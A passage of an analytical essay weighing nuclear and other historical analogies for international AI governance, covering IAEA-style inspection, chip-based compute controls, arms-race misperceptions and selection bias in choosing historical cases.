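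Accounting also works only at places the inspectors know about. The IAEA therefore separates checking that a country's declarations are correct from checking that they are complete. Iran shows why completeness is difficult to check. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) credits the agency's monitoring with uncovering Iran's undeclared enrichment facilities, and offers this as a reason to copy the system for AI. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that an Iranian opposition group exposed the programme in 2002, and that inspectors then went in and confirmed the violation. If the second account is right, the case supports using inspectors to check an allegation, but gives much less reason to expect them to find a secret data centre by themselves.

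Critics also object that private companies lead AI development, whereas states ran the early nuclear programmes. This objection seems weaker against inspection than against a treaty, because Belfield's agency would monitor individual firms and data centres, and national regulators could make cooperation a condition of operating. Companies do complicate the politics, because inspectors may see trade secrets as well as state secrets.

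Another objection is that countries agreed on the dangers of nuclear weapons by 1957, when they founded the IAEA, but do not agree on the dangers of AI. Belfield replies that leading governments already accept that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that independent testing will produce better evidence. The joint call of September 2026 supports the first part of this reply. Testing is less certain to bring agreement, because governments can accept the same test result and still disagree about how much risk to take. A country that believes it is behind in AI, for example, may accept more risk.

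Enforcement is the most serious of these problems. The IAEA reports violations to the UN Security Council and relies on governments to act. After the Council imposed sanctions on Iran, a 2015 deal limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. IAEA inspectors reported that Iran was complying, but the United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions. Iran then began to comply less, and the agreement broke down.

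Wasil and colleagues found similar trouble in the other security agreements they studied. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 but kept using chemical weapons. The convention's inspectorate suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, while Russia protected Syria at the Security Council. Russia also stopped American inspections under New START, the treaty limiting both countries' nuclear arsenals, and then suspended its participation in 2023. Both countries said they would stay within the limits, but neither could check the other's compliance as well as before. In the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates controls on exports of arms and dual-use goods, members decide by consensus, so Russia has been able to block updates to the lists of controlled goods.

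Belfield answers that most assessments judge the IAEA remarkably successful at monitoring and building agreement on safeguards. Both views can be right, because monitoring and enforcement are different tasks. But the precedent for enforcement is less promising for AI than for nuclear weapons, because the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have vetoes on the Security Council and Iran did not. The procedure that led to sanctions on Iran could not be used against either country without its consent. New START is a closer comparison, and it suggests that an AI agreement between the United States and China would last only as long as both wanted it to.

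Wasil and colleagues still conclude that verification is essential, and their best evidence is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. From 1973 to 1991 the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme with more than 50,000 employees, and Western governments learned its scale only from defectors. Inspections would plausibly have made the programme harder to hide. It is less clear that they would have exposed it, since countries could still conceal work at undeclared sites, an objection an American ambassador raised to a proposed inspection system in 2001.

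The paper gives two reasons for that American rejection. In the case study, it says the United States thought the system would not catch cheats, but in the list of lessons, it says the United States wanted to protect proprietary information. Both may have played a part. If weak detection was the main problem, better monitoring technology might persuade countries to accept an AI agreement, but if the main problem was protecting proprietary information, more intrusive technology could make agreement harder. Each of the five case studies also concentrates on a violation, so they are better evidence of how agreements fail than of how often they do.

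### Chips in place of uranium

The objection that software is hard to monitor has a more promising reply. A trained model is a file that people can copy, but training a frontier model takes a vast number of specialised chips, which inspectors could count. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) compares making chips and training models with mining and enriching uranium. Both processes are long, expensive and possible to monitor, and both can lead to safe or harmful products. Strictly speaking, chips correspond to centrifuges, data centres to enrichment plants, and the data that the chips process to uranium.

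Advanced chips are easier to track than nuclear equipment in one respect. Some steps in making them depend on a single company, while between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control. That company, or its government, could record where every chip goes. Belfield describes how auditors might then send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that didn't respond in time might be in use for an undeclared training run, and the auditors would learn this without seeing what the chip was computing.

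A country that refused inspection might also lose access to new chips. Belfield proposes this as the equivalent of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it would let the agency penalize a country without going through the Security Council. The penalty would work best against countries that import their chips and would be much weaker against the country that controls the supply.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison between AI chips and uranium has limits. Chips aren't radioactive, so customs officers can't detect them as they can uranium. The larger problem is that anyone with published or stolen model weights can skip training and run the model, which takes far less computing power. Nuclear weapons have no close parallel, because someone with a bomb design still needs uranium or plutonium, and past programmes struggled even with good designs.

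Chip controls also weaken as hardware and software improve. If the computing power needed for a given capability halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 3 × 10²⁴ in five years. A regulator who watched only for runs above 10²⁶, a common threshold for extra scrutiny, would miss it. Lowering the threshold would help for a while, but would bring in more and more harmless users. Sastry and colleagues therefore suggest that these controls may delay the spread of a capability rather than prevent it, and that society should use the time to prepare.

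Chips could play part of the role that fissile material plays in nuclear inspections, by showing where large-scale training happens. But inspectors can't judge how dangerous a model is from the size of its training run, whereas they know that uranium enriched to 90 per cent is suitable for a bomb. If they find a run of 10²⁶ operations, they know only that somebody should test the resulting model, and capabilities are difficult to test.

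Even this part depends on a forecast. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) describes the focus on computing power as resting on particular scientific hypotheses about how AI develops. Belfield accepts that the case for an agency would be much weaker if larger training runs stopped producing better models, if algorithms became much more efficient, or if developers learned to spread training across many sites. In Vermeer's terms, the last two changes would move AI away from the conditions that suit nuclear governance and towards those in which encryption controls failed.

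### Uses that need less similarity

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) thinks the usual criticism of comparing AI to nuclear technology, that the two are too different, overlooks much of what researchers use the comparison for. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language works that draw on nuclear history, strategy or institutions to advise on AI, then checked their references for more. The resulting 43 works cover the early governance of new technologies, international security strategy, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation.

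According to Hatz, these works use nuclear history in three ways that don't require nuclear technology to closely resemble AI. They draw concepts from this history, use it to warn against policies that failed, and use it to widen the range of policies people are willing to consider.

The review is good evidence that researchers use the analogy in these ways, but weaker evidence that the uses succeed. Hatz left out works that discussed the comparison without engaging enough with a nuclear case or theory, and works that made no recommendations for AI. Someone who thinks nuclear history has little to offer is less likely to have written a paper that meets these criteria.

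Concepts borrowed from another technology have the strongest claim to be useful even when that technology isn't similar to AI. The framework in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) starts from the IAEA's distinction between correct and complete declarations. A country can misreport a data centre or fail to declare it, so the distinction is useful for AI even if the IAEA's methods are not. But a borrowed concept can easily imply a prediction. Hatz's example is "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", an adaptation of nuclear deterrence in which rivals hold back from seeking dominance because each could sabotage the other's AI infrastructure. The term helps people describe such a situation, but we can't tell from the nuclear record whether the threat would deter anyone. That depends on whether each side could detect the other's project in time and disable it.

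A historical case can widen the options people consider even if the technology involved has little in common with AI, because this use supports only a modest conclusion. The Baruch Plan shows that governments have considered giving up a powerful weapon. That may justify spending time on an ambitious proposal, but it doesn't show how likely such a proposal is to succeed.

For a warning from another technology to apply to AI, the two cases must be more alike than Hatz suggests. The review takes the Baruch Plan as a warning that rivals will reject proposals that lock in one country's lead. This applies to AI only if the lead matters as much to today's rivals as the American monopoly did to Stalin. The monopoly must also have contributed to the plan's failure, which is hard to show if, as Zaidi and Dafoe think, several other causes might have been enough to cause it. Hatz also counts it as a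 lesson when researchers find that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI. That can be useful to know, but the evidence comes mostly from studying AI, and the nuclear case only gives researchers a reason to ask.

Ord's warning about secrecy also depends on AI resembling nuclear weapons. Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its security, so Ord advises against delaying AI safety work until just before powerful AI arrives and relying on secrecy to preserve a lead long enough to finish it. This advice assumes that spies could steal the key ideas from an AI laboratory about as easily as from the Manhattan Project, and that a rival with enough chips could use them about as quickly as the Soviets did. Anyone who doubts these similarities has as much reason to question this warning as to question an IAEA for AI.

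## How the choice of cases and analogies can mislead

A researcher can describe a historical case accurately, explain its outcome correctly and show that it resembles AI, and still draw the wrong lesson, because other cases that resemble AI just as closely turned out differently. Whether the fourth premise of a historical lesson holds depends on what the researcher compares AI to and which episodes they then examine.

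### Fifty-five comparisons

In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* (2023), Matthijs Maas lists 55 analogies for AI in five groups. They describe what AI is (a brain, a black box), how it works (an agent, a pattern-matcher), how people relate to it (a tool, an animal), what people use it for (a weapon, a judge), or its side effects (a pollutant). The count is loose because Maas uses "analogy" and "metaphor" interchangeably, and some entries, such as "field of science", are closer to plain descriptions.

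Each analogy for AI makes some policies look natural. Someone who thinks of AI as a field of science will want researchers to publish freely. Someone who thinks of it as a strategic asset, like nuclear weapons, will worry about rival states and the spread of the technology. Someone who thinks of it as a product will turn to product safety law, which may do nothing about risks that arise while a company is still developing a model.

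An analogy can also affect who wins a lawsuit. Plaintiffs in copyright cases have called image generators "collage tools" that store compressed copies of the pictures used in training. Others reply that a generator is more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture. If the inspector analogy holds, training a generator may be fair use, or copyright law may not cover it at all.

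The influence of analogies on policy views has limits. Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which people who read a description of crime as a "beast" recommended law-and-order policies. People who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to measures like those used in public health, though most of them still preferred law and order. Maas's survey lists analogies people use for AI, but it doesn't measure how often any of them changed a law.

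Maas names three risks of using analogies without thinking about them. An analogy can hide the fact that others are available. It can leave out an important trait of the technology or suggest one that isn't there. And it can keep people from understanding the technology on its own terms.

Debates over whether to publish AI research show how an analogy can mislead when the two cases differ in an important trait. In computer security, disclosing a software flaw has usually helped defenders, who can patch it. People who compare AI to computer security may conclude that publishing a dangerous AI capability is also safe. But if the capability is a way of deceiving people, defenders can't fix human susceptibility to deception the way they patch software.

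Maas accepts the use of analogies and doubts that anyone could avoid them. One of his historical examples suggests that rejecting them can also do harm. In the 1950s, Soviet philosophers rejected the comparison between people and machines, and Soviet science came to treat computers only as "tools to think with". The Soviet Academy of Sciences did not recognise the label "AI" until 1987. Maas recommends asking what else one could compare AI to, which features each comparison emphasises or hides, and what kind of regulation each implies.

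### Bias without dishonesty

*Cherry-picking* means citing the cases that favour a conclusion and leaving out those that do not. For example, a campaigner for an AI treaty might know about both the Montreal and Kyoto protocols but mention only Montreal. *Selection bias* is error that arises, even when the researcher is honest, because the cases in a study are not typical of those the researcher could have chosen.

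Famous cases are usually dramatic, so a researcher who starts from them will miss technologies that people worried about briefly and then forgot. Successful agreements are easier to study because they leave behind institutions that keep records and write their own histories. American archives are large, open and in English, which is one reason Zaidi and Dafoe could say so much more about Washington than about Moscow. Some researchers also choose cases that are already in the debate, as Vermeer did. If everybody does this, readers may count ten papers on the IAEA as ten pieces of evidence, though they are closer to one because they all study the same case.

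Gisselquist notes in *Paired comparison and theory development* that scholars quite commonly admit to choosing cases for largely practical reasons and working out the comparison afterwards.

A researcher who studies only successes can't tell whether a feature common among them made success more likely. Suppose people have tried 100 times to restrain a dangerous technology, 20 of these attempts succeeded, and scientists led 16 of the 20. The researcher will see that scientists led 80 per cent of the successes and may conclude that leadership by scientists helps. Whether it does depends on how many of the 80 failures scientists also led.

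| | If scientists led 64 of the 80 failures | If scientists led 16 of the 80 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate when scientists led | 16 of 80, or 20% | 16 of 32, or 50% |
| Success rate when they did not | 4 of 20, or 20% | 4 of 68, or about 6% |

Both columns contain the same 20 successes. In the left column, attempts led by scientists were as likely to succeed as the others, while in the right column they were more than eight times as likely to succeed. A researcher who studies only the successes, however carefully, cannot tell which column is true.

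*How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) shows how studying only successful cases can mislead. Many political scientists had studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, whose economies had grown quickly while their governments kept tight control over workers, and concluded that repressing labour helped growth. Geddes scored a much wider set of developing countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression and compared the scores with economic growth between 1960 and 1982. The more repressive countries did not grow faster. The relationship was slightly negative, and differences in repression accounted for only 7 per cent of the variation in growth.

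When Geddes looked at East Asia alone, however, repression seemed to account for 56 per cent of the variation. East Asian economies had grown unusually fast, so choosing countries by region had much the same effect as choosing them by success. A researcher who studies only treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union could make a similar mistake without choosing any treaty for its success.

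Geddes did not claim to have disproved the theory about labour, since other factors might be hiding a real effect. But she retested three well-known studies in all, using cases chosen without regard to their outcome, and each time reached a different conclusion from the original study.

This criticism applies most strongly to researchers who look for features that successes share. It applies less to a historian who finds a memorandum in which an official explains a decision, because the memorandum is some evidence of cause within a single case. But *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in qualitative research, warns that even researchers with no interest in generalising should worry about the problem.

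### Whether a race is real

Haydn Belfield has argued that countries can be badly wrong about whether they are in a race. Scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, but in June 1942 Germany decided against a full-scale programme. In the late 1950s, American intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles within a few years, a supposed advantage that became known as the "missile gap". In 1961 a new estimate put the Soviet total at four, when the United States had about forty.

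Belfield thinks both American efforts mainly brought dangerous weapons into the world sooner, and worries that people who care about AI safety might support an all-out American project because they wrongly believe that China has one.

These cases show that even very well-informed people can be wrong about a race, but not how often this happens, because Belfield chose cases that turned out to be mistakes. To find out, a researcher would also need cases in which the rival was racing and cases in which a government failed to notice a rival's progress.

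Belfield acknowledges that governments do not always overestimate their rivals. Those that built Dreadnought battleships in the early 1900s may have judged their rivals correctly. Most American officials underestimated the Soviet Union, which built an atomic bomb years before they expected it.

The Soviet biological weapons programme is harder to classify. Belfield counts it as another illusory race, because Soviet leaders wrongly assumed that the United States would cheat on the ban. But after Richard Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969, the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme. The episode supports Belfield's view that fears of a rival can be mistaken, but it is also evidence against the idea that a country can safely assume its rival has stopped.

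In October 1941, Franklin Roosevelt approved the atomic programme that became the Manhattan Project. Germany did not decide against building a bomb until eight months later, so better intelligence could not have told him of that decision then. The case is stronger evidence for continuing to check on a rival once a project is under way than for checking before it starts. When the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned in late 1944 that there was no German programme to deter, he resigned, but no other scientist did.

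The missile gap fits Belfield's argument better, though the Soviet Union did successfully test an intercontinental missile fifteen months before the United States. American analysts wrongly assumed that the Soviets would then build as many as they could.

Critics of the arms-race comparison often propose a different analogy. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* describes a collection of essays from Cambridge University. In it, Verity Harding, a former head of policy at DeepMind, suggests the Space Race, which she thinks shows how diplomacy can turn a dangerous rivalry into a system of rules. She also warns that talk of an AI arms race could become self-fulfilling. Martha Lane Fox, another contributor, recommends learning from aviation, where safety has become part of how companies work.

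The Space Race is a more encouraging precedent if the account ends with the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 than if it continues through the 1980s. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) describes three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989, all of which failed. Harding may still be right that an arms race is a bad model for AI, but that depends on what American and Chinese developers are doing, which historical comparisons cannot establish.

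### Tobacco, oil and the early internet

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill to regulate frontier AI in September 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani, Singer and colleagues use three main historical cases. Tobacco companies knew that smoking was harmful and publicly denied it, which the group takes as a reason to require companies to disclose what they know about risks. Oil companies modelled global warming accurately while telling the public that the science was uncertain, which the group takes as a reason to have outsiders check companies' claims. The designers of the early internet built it for a small, trusted community, which left security flaws that were hard to remove later. The group concludes that governments should act early.

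The Internet Governance Project, an internet policy research group, criticized the internet case when a draft came out in March 2025. The draft described a "missed opportunity to secure the internet", which the group took to mean around 1975. The group pointed out that neither the Internet Protocol nor personal computers existed then, and that nobody intended the research network to become a global public medium. The draft's evidence of early warnings included a 1976 article on computer crime, which the group argued was largely about weaknesses in operating systems.

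The draft also claimed that researchers had identified the relevant flaws "decades earlier" than the Morris worm, a program that spread across the internet in 1988. The critics objected that this would mean 1968 or earlier. More broadly, they argued that people who know how a technology turned out tend to imagine that regulators could have known it too.

The critics are right about the dates. Even the 1976 article appeared only twelve years before the worm, yet Bommasani and colleagues kept both phrases in the final version that June. But the objection is much weaker for the years just after 1988. The worm had already infected between 5 and 10 per cent of the machines on the internet in a day, so the danger was no longer hypothetical, and the network was still small. A more careful version of the case would start with those years and examine what anyone could have required and what it would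 have cost.

The Internet Governance Project counters with the case of OSI, a rival set of network protocols that governments and official standards bodies backed, but which lost to the internet's more informal approach. The project thinks early regulation would have produced clumsy technology and protected the telephone companies. OSI is useful evidence that an official process can fail, but it is only one case, and the project's account of a regulated internet is as speculative as the claim it criticises.

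In the final version of the California report, Bommasani and colleagues say that they do not mean to suggest that AI companies share the motives of tobacco or oil companies, and that no two cases of technological change are entirely parallel. They note that AI systems, unlike the internet, can be tested in isolation by developers. They also add brief accounts of pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts, where they think regulation worked without holding back industry, but acknowledge that a state can enforce such rules within its borders more easily than rules about software.

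These caveats mostly deal with whether AI resembles the cases, and less with how the group chose them. Bommasani and colleagues say they focused on moments when regulation could have changed the outcome. This is a reasonable way to study missed opportunities, but it leaves out moments when regulation would have achieved nothing or done harm. The three main cases are about too little regulation, and the three shorter ones are about regulation that worked. Some commenters on the draft asked for examples of policy failures, and US export controls on encryption would have been an obvious one.

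The recommendations may still be sound. The case for making AI companies disclose more rests partly on a 2024 index in which they scored an average of 15 per cent for openness about their models' effects on society. That score is a reason for concern whether or not the comparison with tobacco companies holds.

### Choosing cases more carefully

Researchers can reduce selection bias by writing down a rule for choosing cases before they know what the cases show. They first have to decide on a *reference class*, the set of past cases they think AI belongs with. Then they should include every case that meets the rule, or a random sample if there are too many.

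Vaynman and Volpe come close to this. To find out why states manage to limit some weapons and not others, they examined all 24 technologies that, by their definition, states have used as weapons or weapon platforms in modern times. They looked at failed negotiations as well as signed treaties. They also left out technologies such as electricity, which improve weapons without being weapons. No treaty limits these technologies, so including them would have made the theory look stronger, but states had little reason to want such treaties.

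Vaynman and Volpe argue that the prospects for arms control depend on how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how widely armed forces and the economy rely on it. If the uses look alike, inspectors need to see a great deal. If the technology is also widely used, giving them that access reveals other secrets. Vaynman and Volpe find that arms control failed for almost every technology with both problems, including drones, cyber weapons and space technology after 1970. The exception is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, but it has fewer uses, so states could accept intrusive inspections.

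One comparison follows the same weapon over time. In 1964 the superpowers discussed freezing their missile forces, but the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for both missiles and spaceflight. The Americans demanded inspections and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s missiles were in underground silos and looked quite different from space rockets. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. This comparison is more persuasive than a count of successes and failures, although relations between the superpowers had also changed.

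General-purpose AI appears to have both features that made agreement difficult. This is a reason to be cautious about applying the success of nuclear inspections to AI, and a researcher who studied only the IAEA would likely miss it. However, some of the categories contain only a handful of technologies, and Vaynman and Volpe classified each one using their own judgment. AI also often improves other weapons rather than being a weapon itself, so their rule might not apply to much of it.

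A researcher without time to build a data set can at least look for the cases most likely to weigh against the conclusion. For Belfield's argument, these are races that turned out to be real, and for the California report, they are early rules that failed. The quickest way to find such cases is probably to ask someone who disagrees with the conclusion.

Larger samples help, but they can have the same bias as a single case. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues analysed 128 arms control agreements made between 1817 and 2021, using a database maintained by the Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* project at Uppsala University. Nearly 40 per cent of the agreements had no oversight. States concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

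This is useful background for anyone who assumes that treaties normally come with inspectors. But it came out of a two-day research event in April 2026, and some details need checking. One heading gives 40 per cent as the share of regulated *weapons* that have no oversight, but the figure is for agreements. The paper also lists the missile limits of the 1970s among the achievements of independent inspection, although Vaynman and Volpe say that the Americans had stopped demanding inspections by then. The 128 agreements are not all independent evidence, because many involve the same countries and some replace earlier ones.

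A more serious limitation is that the sample includes only agreements that states concluded. It omits the Baruch Plan and the failed talks on anti-satellite weapons. A researcher therefore cannot tell from these figures whether demanding verification makes agreement less likely. The 40 per cent of treaties that lack oversight may lack it because governments didn't think it necessary, or those treaties may exist only because nobody insisted on it. The data set in Kreps's *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* suits this question better because it covers agreements proposed since 1945, whether or not they took effect. It still leaves out agreements that nobody thought worth proposing, and Vaynman describes arms control as rare even where both sides might gain from it.

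Wan and colleagues base their main recommendation on one success rather than on the 128 agreements. They suggest that states copy the process that produced the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, in which a group of willing countries set a deadline, allowed voting and included campaigners. The ban attracted 111 signatories, though not the United States, Russia or China. To know whether the process caused the success, one would need to look at groups of willing countries that did the same things and failed.

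Some experimental evidence suggests that using analogies more systematically improves forecasts. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, asked experts to predict the decisions people made in eight conflicts. Experts who relied on their own judgement were right 32 per cent of the time, little better than chance. With the structured method, experts listed analogies, rated how similar each was to the conflict, and matched each analogy's outcome to one of the possible decisions. An administrator then derived forecasts from their answers, and these were right 46 per cent of the time. Accuracy was 60 per cent among experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Experts who worked together did not forecast more accurately than those who worked alone.

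To forecast whether the United States and China will accept inspections of each other's data centres, an expert using the method might list the Baruch Plan, New START and the proposed inspections for biological weapons, rate how similar each is to the data-centre case, and record whether the parties accepted. Writing the list down would make the expert less likely to forget the cases where parties refused.

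The experiment gives less support to other uses of history in AI policy. Green and Armstrong tested predictions of what people would decide, whereas policymakers usually want to know what would happen if they adopted a rule. The experts with two or more analogies may also have done better because they knew more. If so, asking a less experienced person to think of a second analogy would help less. Even with the structured method, more than half of the forecasts were wrong.
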